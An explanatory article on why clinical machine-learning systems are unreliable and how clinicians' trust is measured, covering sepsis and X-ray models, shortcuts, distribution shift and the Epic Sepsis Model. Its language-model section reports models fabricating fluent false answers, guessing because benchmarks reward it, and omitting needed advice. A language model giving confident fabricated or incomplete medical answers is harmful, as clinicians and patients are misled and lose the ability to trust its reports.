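# Why machine-learning systems are unreliable and why clinicians struggle to know when to trust them

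## What reliability, trust and calibration mean

Machine-learning systems in medicine use data about a patient to estimate whether the patient has a disease or is likely to develop one soon. Some look for fractures on X-rays, and others warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers fit a mathematical function to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, instead of writing the rules by hand, and hospitals then apply the function to new patients. Because the rules come from data, developers cannot list in advance the patients for whom a system will make errors. A clinician usually makes the final decision, and must judge patient by patient whether to act on an output that may be wrong.

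Reliability here means how consistently a system gives correct outputs in actual use. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system. Researchers call the fit between trust and the system's accuracy "calibration", a word with a different meaning in statistics.

### From patient data to an alert

A model that predicts sepsis takes in numbers such as age, heart rate, temperature and blood results. A model that reads images takes in the brightness values of the pixels. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights step by step until its outputs for past patients are as close as possible to what happened to them. For a new patient, the model returns a number between 0 and 1, which developers usually present as a probability. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed members of the public a typical classifier, which gave each image of a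 skin lesion a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning that melanoma was more likely.

To turn a probability into an alert, someone has to pick a threshold, say 0.2, above which the software notifies staff. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also interrupts staff over more healthy ones.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 50 of them have. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease who trigger an alert, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease who do not trigger an alert, is 90%.

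| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alerts, 40 are right. This share, about 30%, is the positive predictive value, and it is the figure that matters to a nurse who has just received an alert. It is low because patients without the disease outnumber the ill by 19 to 1, so that 10% of the large group exceeds 80% of the small one. With prevalence standing for the share of patients who are ill, the general formula is:

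positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so two in three alerts would be right. A doctor who works on both wards would therefore have good reason to treat the same alert differently on each.

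Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classifies 895 of the original 1,000 patients correctly, or 89.5%, while a program that never raised an alert would score 95%. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without the disease. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The skin-lesion classifier reached 0.9548 on images its developers had kept out of training. But the AUROC describes only the ranking, and does not reflect how common the disease is or show how many alerts will be right.

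### Two meanings of calibration

Model calibration is the match between a model's predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients to whom it assigns an 80% probability of disease turn out to have it. Researchers often summarize the mismatch as a single number, the expected calibration error. Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. If 50 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, a model that gave every patient a probability of 5% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Halving every probability in a well-calibrated model would leave its AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but would make its probabilities too low.

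Trust calibration is how well a clinician's trust matches the system's accuracy, overall or on the case at hand. The idea comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, whose first subjects were pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, when operators rely on it so much that they stop monitoring it or make biased decisions, from disuse, when they neglect it. (They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who must work with the result.) They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that designers often cause the false alarms by ignoring the base rate when they set the threshold. The 95 false alerts in the example above are a case of this. Early clinical decision-support software also prompted clinicians too often and too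 unspecifically, which led to alert fatigue, then to overrides, and eventually to clinicians abandoning the software, according to the review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*.

The definitions most often used today come from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trusting a system more than its capabilities warrant (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trusting it less (distrust) leads to disuse. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For distrust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

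Lee and See also distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Operators may trust a machine but not use it because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* adds two other factors that affect reliance independently of trust, the risk of the decision and the person's own ability at the task. People may also have to use a system in which they have little trust.

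Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for algorithms. They argue that an algorithm can be reliable but never trustworthy, because unlike a colleague it has no commitments to betray. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* presents this objection and a reply, which is that trusting an algorithm means relying on it while relaxing one's monitoring of whatever makes it reliable. This less demanding definition seems enough for medicine, where the danger is reliance that nobody is checking.

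### Right and wrong advice, followed or rejected

Whether reliance was appropriate depends on whether the advice was correct. The combinations fit in a small table.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| System right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| System wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance comes in two forms. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as giving antibiotics to one of the 95 patients with a false alert. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks one of the 10 ill patients who had no alert. Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag, can cause either error. Omissions are harder to notice because there is no alert for the clinician to accept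 or reject.

The top left cell of the table doesn't distinguish good judgement from blind agreement. When the system is right, the cell includes both a doctor who follows every recommendation without looking at the patient and a doctor who examined the patient and reached the same conclusion alone. Telling them apart requires knowing what each would have decided without the system.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

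The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and only 6 used calibration measures, such as a comparison with a reference standard. Some studies used more than one method.

Self-reports alone cannot show whether trust is appropriate. In the survey *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 165 of 201 physicians (82.1%) said they trusted AI recommendations. The question was about AI recommendations in general, so there is no accuracy figure that would show whether this level of trust was too high. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had no measurement of the system's performance, so it relied on people's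 ratings of their own calibration. This does not solve the problem, because a person who trusts a poor system too much may well believe that the trust is deserved.

People also probably don't answer the question the researcher has in mind. In a study by Ventura and colleagues, 418 members of the British public each rated 15 skin-lesion predictions on separate scales for trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy. The three ratings correlated at between .87 and .93, so participants seem to have reported the same general impression on every scale.

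What people say about AI can be a poor guide to how they act on its advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors about their attitude to AI and then had them prescribe fluid and a blood-pressure drug for simulated sepsis patients. Attitude had no significant association with how close the doctors came to the AI's suggested dose (r = −0.078 for fluid and −0.074 for the drug). Doctors who called the AI's explanations useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely either. The attitude result is limited because enthusiasm for AI in general is not the same as trust in the particular system being used. The study also doesn't settle how far reported trust and behaviour diverge in general, and Strong and colleagues found that the studies in their review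 measured trust in too many different ways to tell.

The usual way to observe reliance is to record two decisions. The participant studies the case and commits to an answer, sees the system's advice, and may then revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found this design in 20 of them. The simplest measures are the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the person agrees with the system, and the switch fraction, the share in which the person changes the first answer after seeing the advice. Neither takes account of whether the advice was right. Two further measures do:

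- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the system right, the share in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was first right and the system wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

Two doctors can follow the software equally often but differ in how often they are right. In an invented example, each reads 100 X-rays for a fracture, with a yes-or-no answer from the software, and at first disagrees with it on 30. The software is right on 20 of those and the doctor on 10. Dr A switches to the software's answer on 15 of the 20 and 5 of the 10, while Dr B switches on 10 of the 20 and all of the 10. Both switch 20 times and end up agreeing with the software on 90 X-rays. But Dr A has a relative AI reliance of 75% and a relative self-reliance of 50%, compared with 50% and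 zero for Dr B. Dr A also gets 20 of the 30 disputed X-rays right, while Dr B gets 10.

Clinical experiments have also used the two-step design. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. The advice therefore had influence, but this percentage doesn't measure whether the influence was good, because it counts changes towards both safe and unsafe doses.

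Experiments that ask participants for their own answer before showing them the system's advice may understate how often clinicians follow wrong advice in routine work. On a ward, the alert often arrives before the clinician has formed a view, and Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which committing to an answer first reduced over-reliance. The evidence also comes mostly from lay people, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

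A deeper objection is that all these measures need a known correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that trust calibration suits well-defined problems, with known options and outcomes, and that researchers have stretched it to decisions where nobody can say what the right answer was. Medicine has both kinds of problem. A biopsy can settle whether a lesion is a melanoma, but doctors have no agreed best dose of fluid in sepsis. Researchers can partly get round this by judging advice as safe or unsafe instead of right or wrong. For the simulation in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, three doctors designed six sepsis cases, and other doctors in a pilot showed 93% agreement with their safe and unsafe ratings. Such ratings are good enough for studying how doctors respond to dangerous advice, but they help less with the many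 doses that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe.

### Average accuracy and the case at hand

Trust can match a system's accuracy on average and still be of little use for a particular patient. In Lee and See's terms, trust has high functional specificity when a person judges the parts of a system separately, for instance software's ability to find a large fracture and its ability to find a hairline one. It has high temporal specificity when it changes with the system's capability from moment to moment and between situations. They use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. A clinician who knows that 30% of sepsis alerts are right, and gives every alert that much credence, is well calibrated on average but has no way to tell the 40 true alerts from the 95 false ones.

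Matching how often one follows a system to its average accuracy can even do harm. If a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, a clinician who always follows it will also be right 90% of the time. A clinician who knows the error rate, and so rejects the system's advice in a randomly chosen 10% of cases, will be right in only 82%. That total comprises 81% from following correct advice and 1% from rejecting wrong advice. Scepticism improves accuracy only when most of the rejected answers are wrong. If the second clinician could recognise half of the system's errors and never doubted a correct answer, they would be right in 95% of cases.

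## Why models that test well fail on particular patients

To reject only a system's wrong answers, a clinician would have to know which patients it gets wrong, and its developers can rarely tell them. Training and testing are both based on average performance, and a system can perform well on average while making serious errors on particular patients.

### What a test score promises

Training amounts to a search for the function with the smallest average error on a sample of past patients. Let n be the number of patients in the sample, xᵢ the data on patient i, yᵢ the outcome that the developers recorded for that patient, and f the model. A loss function, written ℓ, gives each prediction a penalty that grows with the distance between f(xᵢ) and yᵢ. The average penalty is the empirical risk:

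empirical risk of f = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over all n patients

Empirical risk is a model's average error across a sample, so each of n patients has a weight of 1/n. If 50 people in a sample of 100,000 have a rare form of a disease, a model can be wrong about all 50 with little effect on its empirical risk.

Developers then test the model on a random sample of patients whose data they held back from training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a good result as a guarantee about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. This guarantee doesn't apply to any individual patient, and it no longer holds when the patient population changes. The sensitivity and specificity of a laboratory test are also averages, so the lack of a guarantee about individuals is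 not in itself a reason to distrust a model.

Testers can check a conventional program that calculates a drug dose from body weight against a specification, which states the right dose for every permitted weight. A programmer who finds the line of code that causes a wrong dose can correct it for all patients. Nobody can write such a specification for recognizing pneumonia on an X-ray, so developers train a model instead. When the model misreads an image, no line of code is at fault, and the error doesn't show which other images it will misread.

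### Shortcuts

Training a model to minimise average error favours any feature that lowers that error, even one a doctor would not accept as evidence. Such a feature is called a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the training data but is not connected to the disease.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network could also identify which hospital an image came from in more than 99.9% of cases.

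A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. That didn't help on X-rays from Indiana, where the model scored 0.815. To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which the two hospitals differed only in how common pneumonia was. A tenfold difference raised the model's score on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana.

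Models for detecting COVID-19 had a more extreme version of this problem. Many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and their X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that models trained this way lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The models responded to laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which, because the two collections used different styles. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the positive image and rose for the negative one. Performance on images from other hospitals dropped similarly when they trained models on a second pair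 of collections, even though both came from the same region of Spain.

### Underspecification

A shortcut as strong as the one at Mount Sinai should mislead every model trained on those images in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different failure, in which models trained the same way, with equally good test scores, behave differently in use. They call the cause underspecification, meaning that the training data do not contain enough information to single out one function. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified too, since 3 and 7 solve it as well as 5 and 5. A large neural network has many nearly equally good solutions, and arbitrary choices, such as its random starting weights, determine which one training reaches.

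D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. The models differed only in the random starting values used in the last stage of training. On a type of camera that was absent from the training data, their AUROCs varied more than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Two models that were about equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras also differed in calibration on the new one. A hospital that bought one of the ten could not have learned from the standard test results how well it would work on the new camera. D'Amour and colleagues found similar divergence in language models, where fabricated answers are a further problem.

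### Subgroups that the average hides

Even when patients and equipment stay the same, a single overall figure can hide a group for which the model performs badly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, commercial software that scores each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes. Across 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, its AUROC was 0.89. But 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75. Much of the overall AUROC seems to come from ranking very ill patients above people who were about to go home, a distinction doctors need less help making.

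Age had a similar effect in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on the same software at three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 in patients over 69. Nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis triggered an alert, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34. Performance was similar for men and women and across racial groups.

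*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites work in which chest X-ray models missed disease more often in underserved populations. It also cites fracture classifiers, trained on patients of mixed ages, whose specificity fell sharply on children's wrists, where the bones still have growth plates. Developers can check for such gaps only in groups that they have recorded. A model may do badly for years on patients with an old injury or an unusual posture without anyone noticing, because the data don't record those traits.

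### Wrong and proxy labels

The yᵢ in the formula is whatever the developers recorded as the outcome, which may not be the disease. Errors in these labels are hard to detect because the test patients' labels usually come from the same source, so a model that reproduces the errors will score well.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model had labels of this kind, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account of the university's evaluation. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing practice differs between hospitals and departments. It dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the evaluators, pointed out that this trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised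 it. Patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed could enter the training data as not having sepsis, although a warning would be most useful for these patients.

Better definitions only partly solve the problem, because experts disagree about what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores with three established definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one for public-health surveillance. The number of visits with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, so for some patients an alert would be correct under one definition and a mistake under another.

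### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. One example was the new retinal camera, and another is a change in how many patients are ill, which can make an alert unreliable even if the model works exactly as before. Suppose a hospital uses the model from the earlier example, in which 50 of 1,000 patients were ill, on a ward where only 10 of 1,000 are. Sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%.

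| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alert | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 alerts are correct, about 7%, down from about 30%. Overall accuracy rises slightly, from 89.5% to 89.9%, and the AUROC does not change. A manager monitoring either figure would see nothing wrong, but the nurses would answer 13 alerts for each ill patient they found.

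In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change, because patient groups differ in more than how many people have the disease. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the first Epic Sepsis Model at nine hospitals in one network. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common.

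A model can also change the data people later use to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis, so they make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis and the alert more likely to be scored as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility about their own results in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new software arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

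### The Epic Sepsis Model

Several of these causes affect the Epic Sepsis Model, which also has an unusually long record of independent tests. Epic Systems, which held about 41% of the US inpatient market for electronic health records in 2025, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study used a definition of sepsis closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The AUROC was 0.63. The model issued alerts in 18% of all stays, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of alerts were correct. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who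 had not received timely antibiotics, but they were only 7% of the sepsis cases.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. This is a fair description of the dispute, but it doesn't make the original figures reliable for a doctor who wants a warning before treatment starts. Michigan was not an outlier, since Patel and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.65 when they pooled results from 11 sites. They also showed that outside tests sometimes confirm developers' figures. Epic's index of general deterioration scored 0.79 in outside tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own.

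In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, let hospitals retrain it on their own records, and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Currey and Tarabichi published an evaluation of it in an emergency department in 2025, and three larger or more detailed evaluations followed in 2026. The table gives results per hospital visit.

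| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, same patients | 2, locally tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, locally trained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

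The second version is clearly better at ranking patients, and Epic's own figures for this were about right, but most alerts are still false. The same score also means different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37.

The sensitivity figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. Wong, Currey and colleagues left them out because the software gives no dependable score until then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The software's sensitivity was 60% among the rest, so it flagged about 42% of the hospital's sepsis patients in time.

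Results per visit also overstate how well the software works in practice, because they are based on the highest score in a period, whereas staff receive alerts one after another. Tuttle and colleagues checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, silencing the software for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They suspect that early false alerts had silenced later, correct ones.

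That result should not be taken as typical of the software. Using somewhat different methods, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for predictions eight hours ahead, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for four hours. Part of the gap may come from averaging separate results for each hour of the stay, which excludes any accuracy the software gains from sepsis being most common soon after arrival. But in all three evaluations, a single alert was weaker evidence than the per-visit figures suggest.

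### Imaging models at other hospitals

No imaging product has a comparable public record, but the general pattern is similar. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* explains, in connection with COVID-19, that developers often test a model on images from the same source as its training images, and so measure only how well it performs on images from that source. Toma and Yusupov cite a systematic review of radiology models tested on outside data, which found that most lost some accuracy and many lost enough to matter clinically.

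How much performance drops at a new hospital varies widely. Zech and colleagues mention a system for eye disease whose AUROC at outside hospitals ranged from 0.889 to 0.983, which is good even at the lower end. Their own models trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital but not in Indiana, where there were too few pneumonia cases for precise estimates.

A good result at another hospital does not prove that a model detects the disease, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a model that uses it will also score better on the outside test. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* used a more demanding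 design. It trained models on British images, tested them at a separate hospital in Leeds and on images from Spain, and then changed how it classed patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The last step helps to distinguish a model that detects COVID-19 from one that detects any inflamed lung.

### More data, larger models and local retraining

More data helps most when examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or a small subgroup. It doesn't remove a shortcut that is present in every new batch of images. Zech and colleagues' model gained its shortcut when they added images from a second hospital. Changing the mix of images helped. When they sampled the images so that 5% showed pneumonia at each hospital, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original two hospitals.

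That remedy works only for differences somebody has noticed. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers removed the known differences between COVID-19 images and other pneumonia images, including large age gaps and image-processing artefacts, and cropped the pictures to the lungs. Their models still learned to tell the sources apart. One possible reason is that a hospital may reserve a particular X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward, and that machine may leave a recognisable trace in its images. Larger samples don't correct systematic label errors either, so labels taken from billing codes remain unreliable even when they come from a hundred hospitals.

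Larger models handle unfamiliar inputs better on average. D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard image classifier with a bigger one that had first trained on a far larger collection of photographs. On heavily pixelated pictures, the standard model was right 20% of the time and the bigger one 56%. But the bigger model was still underspecified. Copies of it that differed only in random choices during the final training gave different answers on 9% of ordinary photographs and on 25% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. The experiment dates from 2020 and used everyday objects, so it can't show how much current medical models would diverge. Making models smaller doesn't solve the problem either. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models, which lost just as much accuracy at new hospitals.

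Local retraining is meant to address distribution shift, but there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests. All four health systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues had tuned the software before using it, so the researchers could not measure what difference tuning made. The untuned version at the Boston hospitals had an AUROC of 0.86, which is within the range of the tuned versions, but the hospitals differ too much for a firm comparison. A retrained model also learns whatever shortcuts and labelling habits the local records contain. At a hospital where sepsis is rare, most alerts will still be false unless retraining makes the model far more specific.

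The model at Mass General Brigham was trained on about 250,000 of the group's own visits from early 2023. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians, before deciding whether to use it. They saw no decline in its performance from March to August 2024, but it performed worse among admitted patients despite the local training. For predictions eight hours ahead, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A silent trial lets a hospital find out where a model ranks patients least accurately before anyone has to act on an alert, although it doesn't repair the model.

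## How language models go wrong in medical use

The Epic Sepsis Model outputs a risk score, which a hospital can compare with what later happened to the patient, whereas a language model outputs text. Developers train language models to continue text, and clinicians use them to answer questions, suggest diagnoses and draft notes. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use them. One answer can contain a dozen claims and recommendations, so it can go wrong in more ways than a risk score can. It may include a fabricated fact, leave out a necessary test, change with the wording of the question, or repeat the user's mistake.

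### Why training produces fluent false statements

During training, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. To answer a question, the software draws a word from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step checks whether the resulting sentence is true. Thousands of sentences in the training text give starting doses for drugs, so the model learns that a number belongs at that point. If a rare drug's dose appeared only once, or never, the model may spread the probability over several plausible numbers. The software still outputs one of them, in a sentence as fluent as a correct one.

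Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that such errors would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their proof starts from an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do this, because it gives each statement a probability, and one can count every statement above some threshold as valid. If a false statement ends up above the threshold, the model gives it a relatively high probability and will sometimes generate it. For a test set that is half valid statements and half errors, they show that:

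rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements / number of erroneous ones) − δ

The ratio is tiny for a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, which the first stage of training tends to keep small. A model that misclassifies 10% of statements should therefore make errors at least about 20% of the time when it generates text.

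Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because when many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear at all. Kalai and Vempala derived an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gives references to non-existent articles as an example of fabrication. Some medical knowledge does follow patterns. A drug often acts like others in its class, so a model can infer some of its effects, but it has to memorise article titles and many doses.

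Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against this by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

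Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right would score −1 on average, and the model would do better to say "I don't know". The rule helps only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that the argument isn't new, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that others had already criticised all-or-nothing scoring. Other researchers hold that fabrication is inevitable in any language model. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never fabricate if it answered only from a fixed database and output "I don't know" to everything else. That is true, but such a program would be little use to a doctor with an unusual patient. Their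 paper also cites proofs that a model which generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk, and we can't predict from it how much fabrication would fall if benchmarks changed their scoring.

The theory counts each answer as valid or erroneous, but every sentence of a medical answer can be true while the answer omits something the patient needs. Rewarding a model for leaving out doubtful details could make such omissions more common.

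### Omissions in the NOHARM study

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, NOHARM, from 100 questions that doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford. They added 1,000 reworded or altered variants, for a total of 1,100 tasks in ten specialties. For the 100 cases, the researchers listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians, most of them specialists, rated each action on a nine-point scale that combined the balance of benefit and harm with the World Health Organization's definitions of severity. Recommending a harmful action or leaving out a beneficial one counted as an error. An error counted as severe only if all the raters agreed.

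The revised version of July 2026 covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst model. These are estimates of what would happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly, since no patient was treated based on it.

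Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The share was 76.6% in an earlier version of the study, which is the figure Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*. Both figures may be too low, because the lists of possible actions came from eight language models, and an action that none of them proposed would probably not count as missing.

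Omissions in a model's answer are harder to notice than false statements. If an answer about a bladder infection recommends an antibiotic dose, a doctor can look up whether the dose is right. But if the answer never mentions when the patient should come back, checking each sentence won't reveal the omission. To notice it, the doctor has to know independently what the answer should contain, and doctors often consult a specialist because they don't. Doximity, which sells one of the clinical tools, has physicians compare answers with the sources they cite, according to Lazarus. This can expose a claim that the source doesn't support, but it is much less likely to reveal a test that the answer left out.

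Doctors who judge a model by its final diagnosis can also miss what it left out. Mass General Brigham describes a study that gave 21 models information from 29 published cases in stages. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis, but their main weakness was the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should still consider. Every model failed to produce an adequate one more than 80% of the time.

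Asking a model to be cautious doesn't reliably make it safer. In the first version of NOHARM, models that recommended only clearly appropriate actions tended to be less safe because they left out more, but models that recommended too freely were also less safe. In the revised version, a prompt that encouraged complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse.

The risk that a model will leave out needed information also depends on the topic. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from an answer's omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. On one question about harm reduction, which aims to make risky behaviour safer, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2, while four of the five other models averaged 0.2 or less. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several questions in another group, so a doctor could not have used those scores to predict its result on the harm reduction question.

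### Sensitivity to wording

NOHARM included variants of its cases that changed details physicians judged irrelevant to the recommendation. Every model did worse on these variants, although the clinical tools' performance fell less than the general models'. The cause may resemble the shortcuts in X-ray models, whose output depended on features unrelated to the disease, but the study doesn't establish this.

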